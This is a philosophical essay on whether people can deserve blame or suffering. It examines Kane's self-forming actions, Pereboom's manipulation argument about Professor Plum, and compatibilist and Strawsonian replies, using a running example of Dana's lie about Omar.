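Kane, a libertarian about free will, thinks we have free will and that determinism is therefore false. In *Dimensions of Responsibility*, Kane (2019) distinguishes responsibility for expressing one's will from responsibility for having that will, which includes one's character, motives and purposes. Dana expressed her will when she lied, since nobody forced her, and Kane agrees that she could do this in a deterministic world. But he thinks determinism would prevent her from being responsible for having that will.

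Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, calls this deeper kind ultimate responsibility. A person has it for an action only if she is responsible for any cause, reason or motive that was sufficient for the action. If Dana's envy was sufficient for her lie, she must be at least partly responsible for her envy, through things she voluntarily did in the past. If something else was sufficient for those earlier acts, she must be responsible for that as well. Kane agrees that this would go on forever unless some acts in her life had no sufficient cause or motive. He calls these self-forming actions.

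Kane hopes to stop the regress with self-forming actions. When Dana performed one, nothing was sufficient to produce it, so there is nothing further for which she has to be responsible. Strawson's regress continues past this point because he requires her to be responsible for the nature in light of which she chose, even if that nature left the choice open. Kane doesn't require anyone to have made herself from scratch, or every responsible act to be undetermined. Even if Dana's character made her lie inevitable, Kane could still hold her responsible for it if her earlier self-forming actions had helped to produce that character.

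Kane thinks people form themselves when they are torn between motives. His example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help because of her conscience, and to go on because of her ambition. Kane suggests that a conflict like this stirs up chaos in the brain, which makes it sensitive to undetermined events in individual neurons. He pictures two networks of neurons, one for each motive, each producing noise that hinders the other. The woman is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever network reaches the threshold for a choice, she succeeds in doing something she was trying to do and had reasons to do.

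The usual objection is that the outcome would then be luck. Suppose that at twenty-two Dana found a serious mistake in a friend's work and was torn between telling him and telling their boss. She told the boss, and this helped make her the sort of person who would later lie about Omar. Peter van Inwagen imagines God rolling history back to a point before an undetermined event and letting it run again. Mark Balaguer, himself a libertarian, considers a hundred replays of an evenly balanced decision. In a hundred replays of Dana's decision, we should expect her to tell the boss about fifty times and her friend the other times, although she is the same in every replay until she decides. Strawson asks of anyone whose efforts turn out well in this way, "why am I not merely lucky?"

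Kane replies that chance often affects whether we succeed without removing our responsibility when we do. An assassin's arm may waver because of undetermined events in his nerves, but he is still guilty if he hits the prime minister. Kane imagines three assassins who each kill a prime minister, with chances of success of fifty, eighty and a hundred per cent. It would be absurd to sentence them to fifty, eighty and a hundred years in prison. A husband who smashes his wife's glass table in an argument can't excuse himself by saying that chance did it, even if the blow might have been too weak to break it.

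These examples show that people can be responsible for what they do even when chance plays a large part. But the assassin had already decided to kill, and chance affected only whether he succeeded. When Dana was torn, chance affected which of her intentions won. Kane recognizes this difference, which is why he says that she was trying to do both things. But suppose a woman posts two letters, one accepting a job and one declining it, knowing that the post office will lose one of them at random. Whichever letter arrives, she wrote it and meant it. If the acceptance gets through, she is responsible for accepting the job, but it wasn't up to her that she accepted it rather than declined.

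Balaguer would answer that in every replay Dana herself consciously chooses for her own reasons, and that nobody could have more control over an evenly balanced decision. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Dana deserves worse than Mei. If Mei once faced the same dilemma in the same state of mind and happened to choose the other way, the difference between them began with something neither controlled.

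Montminy (2023), in *Libertarian Control and Ultimate Responsibility*, objects that on Kane's model our ultimate responsibility for our character is very limited. It seems that a self-forming choice could only settle a conflict between motives a person already has. Dana was tempted to report her friend because she was already ambitious, and without that ambition she would have had no dilemma. Evidence is another problem, since Kane accepts that no philosophical theory can establish whether the brain contains undetermined events in the right places. If resentment depends on his theory, Omar can't know whether his resentment is justified until neuroscientists find out.

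Neil Levy has turned the worry about luck against compatibilists as well. His Luck Pincer argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, concerns two kinds of luck. Constitutive luck is luck in a person's traits and dispositions. Present luck is luck around the time of the act, such as her mood or the thoughts that happen to occur to her. Levy argues that every morally significant act involves at least one kind, and that either kind rules out responsibility.

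Dana's envy was bad constitutive luck, and if a memory of Omar's kindness might easily have crossed her mind outside the manager's door, her lie was a matter of present luck too. A compatibilist might say that over the years she took responsibility for her envy by deciding whether to restrain it. Levy answers that those decisions came from her original traits or from present luck, and that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". His argument vividly shows how little control Dana had over her history. But it gives Parfit less independent support than it may seem to, since anyone who thinks people can deserve blame for acting from characters they didn't choose will deny that constitutive luck rules out responsibility.

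### Agents as causes

Pereboom thinks the luck objection doesn't quite identify what is wrong with theories like Kane's. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, he puts the problem in terms of who settles what happens. Suppose Dana's moral motives favour telling her friend about the mistake, her selfish motives favour telling the boss, and the two are equally strong. Each decision is then equally likely, so her motives don't settle which one she makes. Kane and Balaguer hold that only events, such as her having a certain desire, help cause a decision. On their view, then, nothing could settle which decision she makes, so Dana doesn't settle it. Pereboom concludes that she lacks the control that basic desert requires. He calls this the disappearing agent argument because the agent has no role in settling the decision.

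Some libertarians try to give Dana a role in the decision by saying that she causes it herself. On this theory, known as agent causation, the cause is Dana, a persisting thing with the power to cause decisions when nothing causes her to do so, rather than her envy or any other event in her. If God replays history and she now tells her friend instead, the two replays differ in how she used this power. Pereboom therefore denies that her choice would be a matter of luck, though he admits that this is controversial.

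Pereboom's own objection to agent causation is that we have good reason to doubt that anyone has this power. When Dana decides, something changes in her brain, and eventually her lips move. If the laws of physics are deterministic, they fix what the particles in her brain will do. So if nothing fixes her decision, we should expect some of those particles to depart from the laws. An agent-causal libertarian might say that free decisions always happen to agree with what the laws predict, but Pereboom thinks this would be too wild a coincidence to believe.

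Most physicists think that some laws are only probabilistic, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 independent possible actions, and the physical part of each has a probability of 0.32, given everything that has happened so far. Under these laws, we should expect about 3,200 of the actions to occur, and the number would almost certainly fall between 3,050 and 3,350. But if free agents settle each case themselves, and the probabilities don't constrain them, there is no reason why their choices should add up to anything near 3,200. If they always did, that would be another wild coincidence.

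A defender of agent causation could accept that the statistics in human brains depart from what physics predicts, and expect scientists to discover this. This seems to be the more honest way to hold the theory, because the theory could then turn out to be false. But our current physical theories give us very little reason to believe it, as Shoemaker agrees in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a review of Pereboom's 2014 book of the same name.

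Strawson would object even if the discovery were made. Dana, the persisting thing, would still have used her power to lie because of what she was like, or else for no reason that explains why she lied rather than kept quiet. So she would not be responsible for herself in the way he requires. Pereboom doesn't require this, so if Dana had caused her own decision and nothing had caused her to do so, he could allow that she deserved blame for it in the basic sense, even though she never chose her envy.

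### Professor Plum

Pereboom's objections so far apply only to people who think determinism is false. He argues against compatibilists with four stories in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage and succeeds. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes the stories in their 2014 form.

In all four, Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. The murder is in character, since selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him, and his desire to commit it isn't irresistible. He wants to act on this desire. He responds to reasons, and would have spared White if he had expected the consequences for himself to be bad enough. He can also understand moral reasons and act on them, and often does so when little is at stake for him. The stories differ only in why he reasons as he does:

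1. Neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's brain at any time by a kind of radio. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and they know that this will lead him to kill her. Without the button he wouldn't have done it.
2. The neuroscientists don't intervene during Plum's adult life. They programmed him at its beginning so that his reasoning would often be selfish, and so that in these circumstances he would decide to kill White.
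3. There are no neuroscientists. The training practices of Plum's community made him reason in the same selfish way, and they had done so before he was able to prevent it or change it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature make his selfish reasoning and his decision inevitable.

In an earlier version of the first story, the neuroscientists controlled Plum's thinking from moment to moment. Critics objected that a person controlled this way hardly acts at all. In the later version, the neuroscientists press a button only once, and Plum does his own reasoning.

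Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first story. He extends this verdict to the others by the principle that if Plum isn't responsible in one story, and the next doesn't differ in any way relevant to responsibility, then he isn't responsible in the next one either. Pereboom argues that it can't matter whether the neuroscientists intervene a few seconds before the murder or forty years before it, so if Plum isn't to blame when they press the button, he isn't to blame when they program him. He also finds no relevant difference between programming a child and training one so early and thoroughly that the child could do nothing about it. Finally, Plum doesn't control the causes that shape him in the strict community, and he doesn't control the ordinary causes that shape him in a deterministic world either.

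Pereboom argues that the neuroscientists' intentions can't be what excused Plum, so it doesn't matter that nobody in the last story is trying to make him a murderer. Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance and has no designer. If this machine affected Plum's brain in exactly the same way, Plum would seem no more responsible than before.

A chain of small steps can be misleading, since a man can go bald although no single hair makes the difference. So the argument also depends on Pereboom's explanation of the verdicts. He thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first three stories, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond his control causally determine his decision. This is just as true in the fourth story. If the explanation is right, it applies directly to every act in a deterministic world, and we don't need to go through the stories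 one by one. If the button excuses Plum because of some other feature, the argument fails, even if it's hard to say at which step that feature disappears.

Compatibilists either accept that Plum is responsible in every story or look for a difference between the stories that explains why he is responsible in only some of them. For instance, Buckareff (2025) claims in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum doesn't act intentionally in the first story.

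Dana is much like the third Plum, because she grew up among people who got ahead by running others down. If Omar discovered that someone had pressed a button just before she went to see the manager, he would probably turn most of his anger on that person. Learning about her family might make him a little less angry, but learning that determinism is true probably wouldn't affect him at all. Pereboom thinks these reactions are inconsistent, and that we usually overlook ordinary causes when we blame people.

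If the four-case argument succeeds, it proves that meeting all the compatibilist conditions isn't sufficient for basic desert, and that no one has basic desert if determinism is true. It proves nothing about a world in which determinism is false. Since basic desert covers praise too, the same would hold for people who do admirable things. Albert Einstein drew this conclusion about himself in a 1929 interview that Caruso and Pereboom quote, saying "I claim credit for nothing" because forces beyond his control had determined everything.

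### Hard incompatibilism

Pereboom combines these arguments into a position he calls hard incompatibilism. If factors beyond our control determine what we do, we are in the position of the fourth Plum, and no one basically deserves blame or praise. If they don't, and our decisions result from undetermined events, we don't settle which decisions we make. Agent causation would let us settle them, but it fits badly with what we know about physics.

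Another possibility is that free decisions have no causes at all. Carl Ginet, who defends a view of this kind, agrees that a person makes her basic actions happen. Pereboom replies that making something happen looks like causing it, and that anyone who does exclude causes has yet to explain what a person's control over her decisions consists in.

The part of the argument about determinism matters even if quantum events are random. The philosopher Ted Honderich thinks that randomness among particles would make no difference to choices, or even to ordinary electrochemical activity in the brain, so we would still have what he calls "determinism-where-it-matters". If he is right, Dana's decision to lie was inevitable for all practical purposes, and what Pereboom says about Plum applies to her.

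Hard incompatibilism reaches Parfit's conclusion from a different premise. Parfit thinks Dana could deserve to suffer only if she were responsible for being how she is, while Pereboom requires only that she settle what she does and that factors beyond her control don't determine how she settles it. Pereboom's requirement is easier to accept, because someone who thinks it excessive to demand that Dana created her own envy may still think she can't deserve to suffer for an act that was inevitable before she was born. But it also makes the conclusion depend on what the world is like. If neuroscientists found that human decisions regularly departed from the statistics that physics predicts, Pereboom would have to reconsider his position, but Strawson wouldn't. Parfit's premise still needs support from the Basic Argument or something like it.

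As Shoemaker reports, Pereboom concedes that his case isn't decisive. But he thinks it is strong enough to give us a moral reason to treat wrongdoers as if no one basically deserved to suffer, because the justification for harming people must meet a high standard. A judge who sees a serious chance that Pereboom is right should therefore not send Dana to prison merely because she deserves it. This reasoning has less force against Omar's anger, especially if he keeps it to himself and it never harms Dana.

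## The case that desert does not require ultimate sourcehood

Nayfeld's question to Parfit still needs an answer. If Dana's lie was wrong simply because she would have kept quiet if she had chosen to, why must she also be responsible for her envy to deserve to suffer for the lie?

Parfit may have asked for more because he feared that accepting desert leads to retributivism. Nayfeld suggests he thought that if anyone can deserve to suffer, we must punish criminals even when it benefits nobody. But this doesn't follow. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that if someone deserves a thing, that is always a reason to give it to her, though not always a conclusive one. Omar could think that Dana deserves a miserable month and also that nobody should arrange one. So the defender of desert only has to show that someone who didn't make her own character can still deserve something unwelcome.

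### A condition that nothing could meet

Galen Strawson and Parfit both took the impossibility of ultimate sourcehood to show that people lack something desert requires. Chappell, on *Philosophy, et cetera*, instead becomes less inclined to believe in the requirement when he reflects that nothing could ever satisfy it. Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, considers the wish to be our own creators and asks why we should think that nothing less is good enough if the idea may not even be coherent.

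The word "solid" illustrates this reasoning. Physicists discovered that the atoms in a table are mostly empty space. Most of us would say that anyone who concludes that no table is solid, because solid things have no gaps, has the wrong idea of solidity. We learned the word from things like tables and ice, in contrast to water and smoke, and the table still holds up the cup. We learned "deserve" from examples too. A child hears that the boy who snatched a toy deserves a telling-off and that the boy who tripped over it doesn't. If an account of desert implies that the two boys deserve exactly the same, and that no possible pair of boys could differ in what they deserve, we have some reason to suspect the account.

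Skeptics can answer that a concept may have no instances. People in Salem also learned "witch" from examples, as their neighbours applied it to particular women, and they should have concluded that there were no witches. This reply holds even if ultimate sourcehood is impossible. The phrase "the largest prime number" describes something impossible, and nobody infers that it must mean some other number.

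The impossibility of ultimate sourcehood doesn't settle whether anyone can deserve anything, because that also depends on what we use the word "deserve" for. People gave up "witch" because they had used it to pick out women with supernatural powers, and there weren't any. They kept "solid" because solid things still did almost everything people had wanted from them. Whether we should keep "deserve" may depend on what the person is supposed to deserve. When Omar says that Dana deserves a reproach, he is distinguishing her from someone who passed on a false story by mistake or under threat, and this distinction doesn't depend on whether she created herself. Someone who says that a sinner deserves eternal torment may well be assuming that the sin began only with the sinner.

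Hartman finds ambivalence in common sense. For example, people say it's unfair to blame a man for what he couldn't help, but they also blame a cruel man for his cruelty even when they know how his father treated him.

None of this does much to refute Pereboom. Agent causation might meet his condition, so he isn't asking for something impossible. To answer him, compatibilists have to show that some lesser kind of control is enough for desert.

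### What compatibilists ask for instead

The hypothetical "could" gave the wrong result for the soldier drugged by a secret agent. Many compatibilists have since stopped asking what else a person could have done, largely because of a story by Harry Frankfurt, which McKenna retells. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, Black also wants Smith shot, and has arranged to take control of Jones if he seems about to back out. Jones doesn't back out, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, but it's hard to see how an arrangement that played no part in the shooting could excuse him. If it doesn't, we should judge Jones by the process that actually led him to shoot.

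In a review of Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, John Martin Fischer summarises the account he developed with Mark Ravizza. On this view, a person is responsible for an act if the kind of process that actually produced it, which they call the "mechanism", is her own and responds to reasons. We test for responsiveness by keeping the process the same and changing the reasons. Dana lied after weighing her prospects. If she had known that the manager was about to check every receipt, the same sort of weighing would have led her to keep quiet. She could also recognise that Omar's livelihood was a reason not to lie. Fischer and Ravizza require people to recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern that includes some moral reasons. For acting on reasons, they require only that in some possible situation the same process would have led the person to act on a sufficient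 reason to do otherwise.

A toddler fails this test because he recognises too few reasons. A woman who compulsively washes her hands may recognise that her skin is bleeding and that she is missing her train, and wash them anyway. She might stop if the house caught fire, which is awkward for a theory that requires only one situation in which she would stop. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a different process takes over in an emergency.

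Now suppose that Dana lied because a hypnotist had instructed her to lie when the clock struck three. Checking receipts would have made no difference, and the process wouldn't have been her own. Fischer and Ravizza think that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. Dana came to see that her choices have effects in the world, and to accept that others may fairly resent or thank her for them. She must also have based these beliefs on evidence in an appropriate way, a condition that is meant to exclude planted beliefs. She took responsibility in this way for how she ordinarily makes up her mind, but never for acting on the hypnotist's suggestions.

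The second of these conditions has an odd consequence. If the Basic Argument convinced Dana, she might sincerely stop accepting that she was a fair target for resentment, and she could then have an excuse for her next lie.

R. Jay Wallace's account of blame avoids this oddity because it doesn't depend on what people believe about their own responsibility. He thinks we may hold people to moral obligations if they have "the power of reflective self-control", the power to grasp moral reasons and govern their behaviour by them. Someone with this power who violates her obligations deserves blame. She can have the power without using it, just as a pianist who refuses to play can still play. Dana had it when she stood outside the manager's door. A small child hasn't developed it. The hand-washer has it in most of her life but not at the sink, and the hypnotised person loses it while the suggestion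 controls her.

On Frankfurt's own account, people have desires and also wishes about which of those desires should move them to act. The hand-washer wants to wash her hands but wishes this desire didn't move her. Dana wanted to get ahead and was content to act on that desire. A toddler has no opinion about which of his desires should move him, and a hypnotised person, once she found out, would probably disown the desire that moved her. But on this view Dana might escape responsibility by being ashamed of her envy while she acted on it. That seems wrong, and it's one reason to look at what a person cares about. Her lie showed that she cared more about promotion than about Omar, whether or not she liked this about herself.

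Kane objects to Frankfurt's account by pointing to *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose founder has conditioned the residents since childhood to want only what they can have. The residents are wholehearted about their lives, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. Kane thinks they lack free will because other people created their purposes. Frankfurt can't object to the conditioning so long as the residents are content with the desires that move them. Wallace, Fischer and Ravizza can at least ask whether it left the residents able to recognise and act on reasons for living differently.

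None of these accounts requires people to have created the capacities they use, but those capacities still matter a great deal to us. Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, points out that people pay a lot of money for therapy to free them from compulsions. If the hand-washer's therapy works, she gains control over her life, even if determinism made her cure as inevitable as her illness. Skeptics agree that she gains control and is better off, and that Dana differs from a child, but they deny that this difference is enough to make Dana deserve blame in the basic sense.

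### From the act to its sources

Strawson's regress supports that denial. Its first premise is that Dana is responsible for lying only if she is responsible for the way she was, so compatibilists need to reject that premise.

Skeptics hold that people are responsible for their actions only if they are also responsible for the sources of those actions, however far back. This claim can't rest on a general rule that whatever is true of a thing must be true of its sources, because a novelist is the author of her novel even though she didn't write the books that taught her to write. Skeptics need a reason to think that responsibility in particular works this way.

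One candidate is a principle that van Inwagen uses in a related argument. It says that if no one is responsible for one fact, or for its leading to a second, then no one is responsible for the second. For example, if no one is responsible for the fact that a cobra bites John, or for the fact that he dies if it bites him, then no one is responsible for his death. Likewise, if no one is responsible for Dana's envy, or for the fact that envy like hers leads to lying, then no one is responsible for her lie. McKenna replies that the snakebite is no evidence about Dana, because dying of a bite isn't something John does, and he makes no decision and weighs no reasons. To support the principle we need examples in which people do these things, and there the compatibilist will deny that responsibility disappears.

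A compatibilist can also explain why blame requires people to have chosen their acts without requiring them to have chosen their characters. Dana's choice to lie reveals how little she cared about Omar. If she had said the same words in her sleep, they would not have revealed this. That gives us a reason to ask whether she chose the lie, but not whether she chose to be so indifferent to him, because her indifference is what we wanted to find out about.

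I think this explains well why her lie expresses ill will, whatever its origin. It explains less well why she deserves to suffer, since a skeptic can agree that she was indifferent and still ask why her pain should count for less. Whether this question also threatens Omar's resentment depends on whether resenting her involves thinking she deserves to suffer.

Responsibility can develop gradually within a life, even though the regress may make it look as though it must be either complete from the start or absent forever. English began gradually too. Everyone who learned it as a child learned it from people who already spoke it, yet it had a beginning, because it developed from something that wasn't quite English. Smilansky observes that it would be monstrous to blame a one-year-old for waking his parents in the night for a bottle of milk, and perfectly reasonable to blame a seventeen-year-old.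 Between those ages he became able to consider his parents. A skeptic can rightly say that he still didn't choose the temperament he began with, but compatibilists don't claim that he did.

McKenna concludes that the demand for an ultimate source merely expresses the intuition that determinism rules out responsibility, and so can't be used to argue that it does. He is right that the demand won't persuade anyone who doesn't already find it plausible. But a compatibilist who just rejects the demand won't persuade a skeptic either. Manipulation cases are more useful, because people often have firm opinions about them without having a theory of free will.

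### Looking for a difference between the Plums

In Pereboom's four stories, the causes of Professor Plum's decision to kill Ms White range from a neuroscientist pressing a button to an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. McKenna distinguishes two ways to resist Pereboom's argument. A soft-line reply is to accept that Plum isn't responsible when manipulated, but look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. A hard-line reply is to accept that there may be no such difference, but question whether the manipulation clearly excuses him.

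Fischer is inclined to distinguish the first two stories. In the first, the neuroscientists press a button that replaces Plum's own reasoning process with one for which he never took responsibility. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. He grows up, takes responsibility for the way he reasons, and acts accordingly. We all start with dispositions we didn't pick, and Fischer thinks responsibility depends on what we do with them.

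In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom answers that the button doesn't have to replace Plum's own reasoning. People behave worse after bad news and judge others more harshly when they smell something disgusting, but we still consider their reasoning their own. The button works the same way, by briefly strengthening a selfish tendency Plum already has.

Pereboom adds numbers to show that the tendency isn't irresistible. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of egoism are just enough to make Plum decide to kill White. Because extra units are expensive, they produce exactly 15. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units to make him kill her, so he would have spared her. Eddy Nahmias suggested that we instead excuse Plum because we assume the neuroscientists would have increased the dose if he had been a better man. So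 Pereboom specifies that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

This makes the story a better match for compatibilist accounts, but it also makes Plum's innocence less obvious. We blame people who behave badly because they are in a bad mood. Fischer suggests that if the urge was strong but resistible, Plum might be responsible for the murder, though much less to blame. Pereboom replies that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the decision. But the past guarantees Plum's decision just as firmly in an ordinary deterministic world, so someone who isn't troubled by that may not be troubled by the calculation.

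Fischer's proposal also has a problem, because in the second story the neuroscientists determine both what Plum starts with and what he does with it. Pereboom can therefore repeat that the delay between their intervention and his action makes no difference.

Fischer admits that the cases are difficult and that his published replies may not have been entirely consistent. He also thinks that compatibilists don't need a decisive victory here. A football team that begins the last quarter two touchdowns ahead can lose that quarter by one touchdown and still win the game. He thinks his version of compatibilism has such a lead, partly because it doesn't make whether we are responsible depend on what physicists discover. This is reasonable if one agrees that it has the lead, but many skeptics think that compatibilism was never ahead.

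McKenna thinks that soft-line replies usually only postpone the difficulty. When a compatibilist finds a condition that the manipulated Plum doesn't meet, Pereboom can rewrite the story so that Plum meets it. If neuroscientists could in principle reproduce the causes of an ordinary free act, there will eventually be a version in which Plum meets every condition the compatibilist proposes.

### Running the cases backwards

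McKenna therefore begins with the ordinary Plum in a deterministic world. This Plum can feel remorse or pride about killing White. He resents people who wrong him and is grateful to people who help him, and he developed morally as healthy children do. Someone undecided about free will should say it isn't clear that this Plum lacks responsibility. But if Pereboom is right that the four stories don't differ in any relevant way, it isn't clear that the Plum with the button lacks responsibility either. McKenna doesn't claim that Plum *is* responsible. Pereboom's argument depends on a clear verdict that he isn't, so serious doubt about that verdict is enough to block the argument.

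In a reply that McKenna discusses, Pereboom objects that this misdescribes what an undecided person should do. Someone convinced that nothing could settle the matter would stay unsure about all four stories. But someone still inquiring should welcome a similar case with a clearer answer. If she is unsure about the ordinary Plum but confident that the button excuses him, she should use the button case to decide the ordinary one.

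This is a strong reply, and McKenna concedes that the manipulation cases should make an undecided person somewhat more sympathetic to Pereboom. But he thinks other cases should influence her too. Nomy Arpaly points out that religious conversions, the birth of a child and hormonal changes can transform people's values without their choosing it, and that we usually still hold them responsible. McKenna adds the example of Ann, whose parent died slowly during her childhood. She came to believe that life shouldn't be squandered, and she regards this history as a source of her freedom. Pereboom accepts that most people will consider Ann responsible for acting on these values, and that this counts against his view, but he says we can still celebrate her achievement.

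McKenna gives more weight to judgments about Ann than to judgments about Plum, because people learned to use the concept of responsibility in a world where nobody controls anyone else's brain by radio. Pereboom disagrees. He thinks we overlook the causes of what people do in ordinary life, and that cases like Plum's correct this. Both explanations are plausible, and I can't see how to choose between them without already having a view about whether those causes matter.

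Ann is also an easy case, because her history made her admirable. McKenna mentions a harder one, the murderer Robert Harris, whose case the philosopher Gary Watson examined. Harris killed two teenage boys after a childhood of extraordinary abuse, and many people feel ambivalent about blaming him once they learn of the abuse. If judgments about real people should count for more, this ambivalence should count too. McKenna thinks it gives the skeptic less support than the button does, but it does suggest that a terrible history can reduce blame. Patrick Todd has argued that this is all the skeptic needs. McKenna accepts that manipulation may reduce blame but denies that this refutes compatibilism.

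Sofia Jeppsson has defended another version of the hard-line reply. Dwayne Moore argues that her version and McKenna's both fail, and he says that both rely partly on how things look from the agent's perspective. One worry is that Plum doesn't know about the button, so we can't learn from his perspective whether it matters.

Neither side thinks it can force the other to agree. Pereboom says his argument isn't "rationally coercive", and that he couldn't call a compatibilist irrational merely for having different intuitions about Plum. McKenna calls compatibilism an odd view that conflicts with some of our intuitions, but he thinks skepticism conflicts with others.

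### Smilansky's compatibility dualism

For more than thirty years Smilansky has argued that compatibilists and skeptics are both partly right. He calls this view compatibility dualism, and in defending it he assumes that no one has the kind of freedom that libertarians such as Kane believe in. He says the two sides largely agree about the facts but disagree about how high to set the bar for responsibility. Both accept that a man choosing between schnitzel and spaghetti will get whichever he prefers, and that he would choose the same dish again if he and his circumstances were exactly the same. Smilansky thinks philosophers wrongly assume they must choose a single bar for every purpose, which he calls the Assumption of Monism.

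The low bar makes sense when parents decide whether a seventeen-year-old is responsible enough to borrow the car. If he turns out not to be, they may reasonably scold him or punish him moderately. It would be absurd to treat a toddler this way. Smilansky thinks that paying attention to such differences is part of respecting people, and not merely useful. He accuses skeptics who demand self-creation of perfectionism, because they set a standard that no one could reach and then treat everyone as equally lacking in responsibility.

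The high bar matters more in the case of a prisoner who meets every compatibilist condition. He is a sane adult who planned his crime and has no excuse. He spends the best years of his life in horrible surroundings and may never be happy again, even after his release. Smilansky thinks that, on a deeper view, this man was doomed, since his decision was "an unfolding of the given" and he never had the chance to be formed differently. Wallace argues that this sort of thought isn't what makes it unfair to blame people who have ordinary excuses. Smilansky replies that there may be more than one kind of unfairness. This seems right, since excusing the hand-washer for one reason doesn't show that the prisoner has no complaint of another kind.

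In practice, Smilansky would keep most of our distinctions between people who control what they do and people who don't, but he would have us judge less harshly. Omar could hold Dana to account for her lie while remembering that she didn't choose to become someone who would tell it. Smilansky offers no formula for how much less harshly Omar should judge her, and he expects that we will often be uncertain about the balance we strike and dissatisfied with it.

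A skeptic may also ask whether or not Dana basically deserves blame. Smilansky thinks this question encourages an all-or-nothing answer. He says people can deserve praise for their good will and effort because praise fits what they did, not because it is useful, but that this desert is more limited than the kind libertarian freedom would support. The idea of limited desert is at least intelligible, because we already accept that someone can be partly at fault. But Pereboom can fairly reply that limited basic desert is still basic desert, and that Smilansky needs to explain why Plum has any.

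Like Smilansky, Parfit sets a low bar for wrongness, indignation and gratitude, and a high bar for deserving to suffer. The prisoner's case suggests a reason for this, since whether someone had a fair chance to be different seems to matter more when we are going to ruin his life than when we are going to criticise him. But Smilansky doesn't share Parfit's sharp boundary. He thinks the prisoner deserves his punishment to some extent, though it is also unjust. He also thinks that, from the deeper perspective, Mei's kindness was as much an unfolding of the given as Dana's envy, so the gratitude Mei receives loses something too.

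## Strawson's view that the attitudes need no outside justification

Both sides in the dispute over Professor Plum look for the kind of control that would justify blame and then ask whether people have it. In "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson instead started from resentment and gratitude as people actually feel them, and asked what makes us give them up. He concluded that a belief in determinism doesn't make us give them up, and that the attitudes as a whole need no outside justification.

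### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson addressed two groups. Those he called optimists think that blame and punishment could survive the discovery that determinism is true, because they regulate people's behaviour. Moritz Schlick held a view of this kind. Jonathan Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, illustrates it with a murderer whose violence came from a brain tumour. On this view, blaming him is useless because threats wouldn't have stopped him, and the same goes for babies and people under torture. But Dana would have kept quiet if she had expected to lose her own job over the lie, so blaming her may do some good.

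Schlick's theory picks out roughly the right people to blame, but its reason for blaming them is to improve them, and Omar isn't trying to improve Dana. Bennett observes that someone who blamed people only for the effect the blame would have could be perfectly cheerful, though he might have to pretend otherwise. Schlick's followers also want to replace blame with something like therapy, but they never suggest replacing gratitude with a scheme for encouraging favours, although their reasoning applies to both.

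Pessimists feel that something is missing here. They insist that Dana must really deserve the blame, and that this requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed that something was missing, but thought it was resentment, indignation and the other reactive attitudes. He believed that we can recover everything we mean by guilt and desert by attending to these attitudes, without any further fact about the origin of Dana's will. He dismissed the pessimist's supposed intuition that blame is the fitting response to a free act as a "pitiful intellectualist trinket".

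Strawson admitted that he didn't know what the thesis of determinism is. He thought he could manage without knowing, because any version of it must apply to all behaviour alike. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We give up resentment towards someone either because she showed no ill will or because she can't take part in ordinary adult relationships.
2. Determinism doesn't imply that nobody ever shows ill will, or that nobody can take part in such relationships.
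3. So determinism gives us no reason to give up resentment.
4. We couldn't give up the reactive attitudes altogether anyway.
5. If we could, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain and lose, and not on whether determinism is true.

### Excuses and exemptions

Philosophers now call a plea like "she didn't know" an excuse, and a plea like "she's only a child" an exemption. Dana has an excuse if she believed the story she told, or if someone threatened her child to make her tell it. Strawson thought offering and accepting excuses is an essential part of ordinary relationships, since things often go wrong in them.

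An exemption changes how Omar sees Dana herself. Sometimes the change is temporary, as when someone acts under great strain or on a hypnotist's suggestion and we say that she wasn't herself. Strawson was more interested in people who are themselves but still stand outside ordinary adult relationships, such as small children and people with severe delusions. *A Puzzle Concerning Gratitude and Accountability* offers one reason why blaming them is out of place. When we blame someone, we normally address her and expect a response, and a toddler can't understand what we mean.

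Strawson wrote as though reactive attitudes grow out of existing relationships, but people also resent strangers and feel grateful to dead benefactors. Bennett suggests instead that the attitudes point towards a relationship, real or imagined. If a stranger robs Omar, Omar's resentment prepares him to confront the thief. Resentment would be out of place towards a man too deluded for any real confrontation, even if Omar had known him for years.

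Towards people who are exempt we tend to take the objective attitude, which can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, though not the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson says we can fight such a person but not quarrel with him, and negotiate but not reason with him. We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults. Omar, tired of being angry, might study Dana as he would a difficult client, asking what sets her off and what would stop her. Strawson thought people do this for relief, for reasons of policy or out of curiosity, but can't keep it up for long.

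Determinism wouldn't give everyone an excuse, because it doesn't imply that people who do harm never know what they are doing, or that they always have an acceptable reason for it. Strawson remarks that a world in which every injury had such an excuse would be a world of universal good will.

Strawson dismisses a universal exemption more quickly, arguing that abnormality can't be everyone's condition. Taken literally, this is only a point about the word "abnormal". If a virus blinded everybody, blindness would no longer be abnormal, but nobody could see. Strawson's better reason is that we exempt the deluded man because he can't deal with other people, and determinism doesn't make everyone like him. Dana can make friends, apologise and resent being lied to, whether or not determinism is true.

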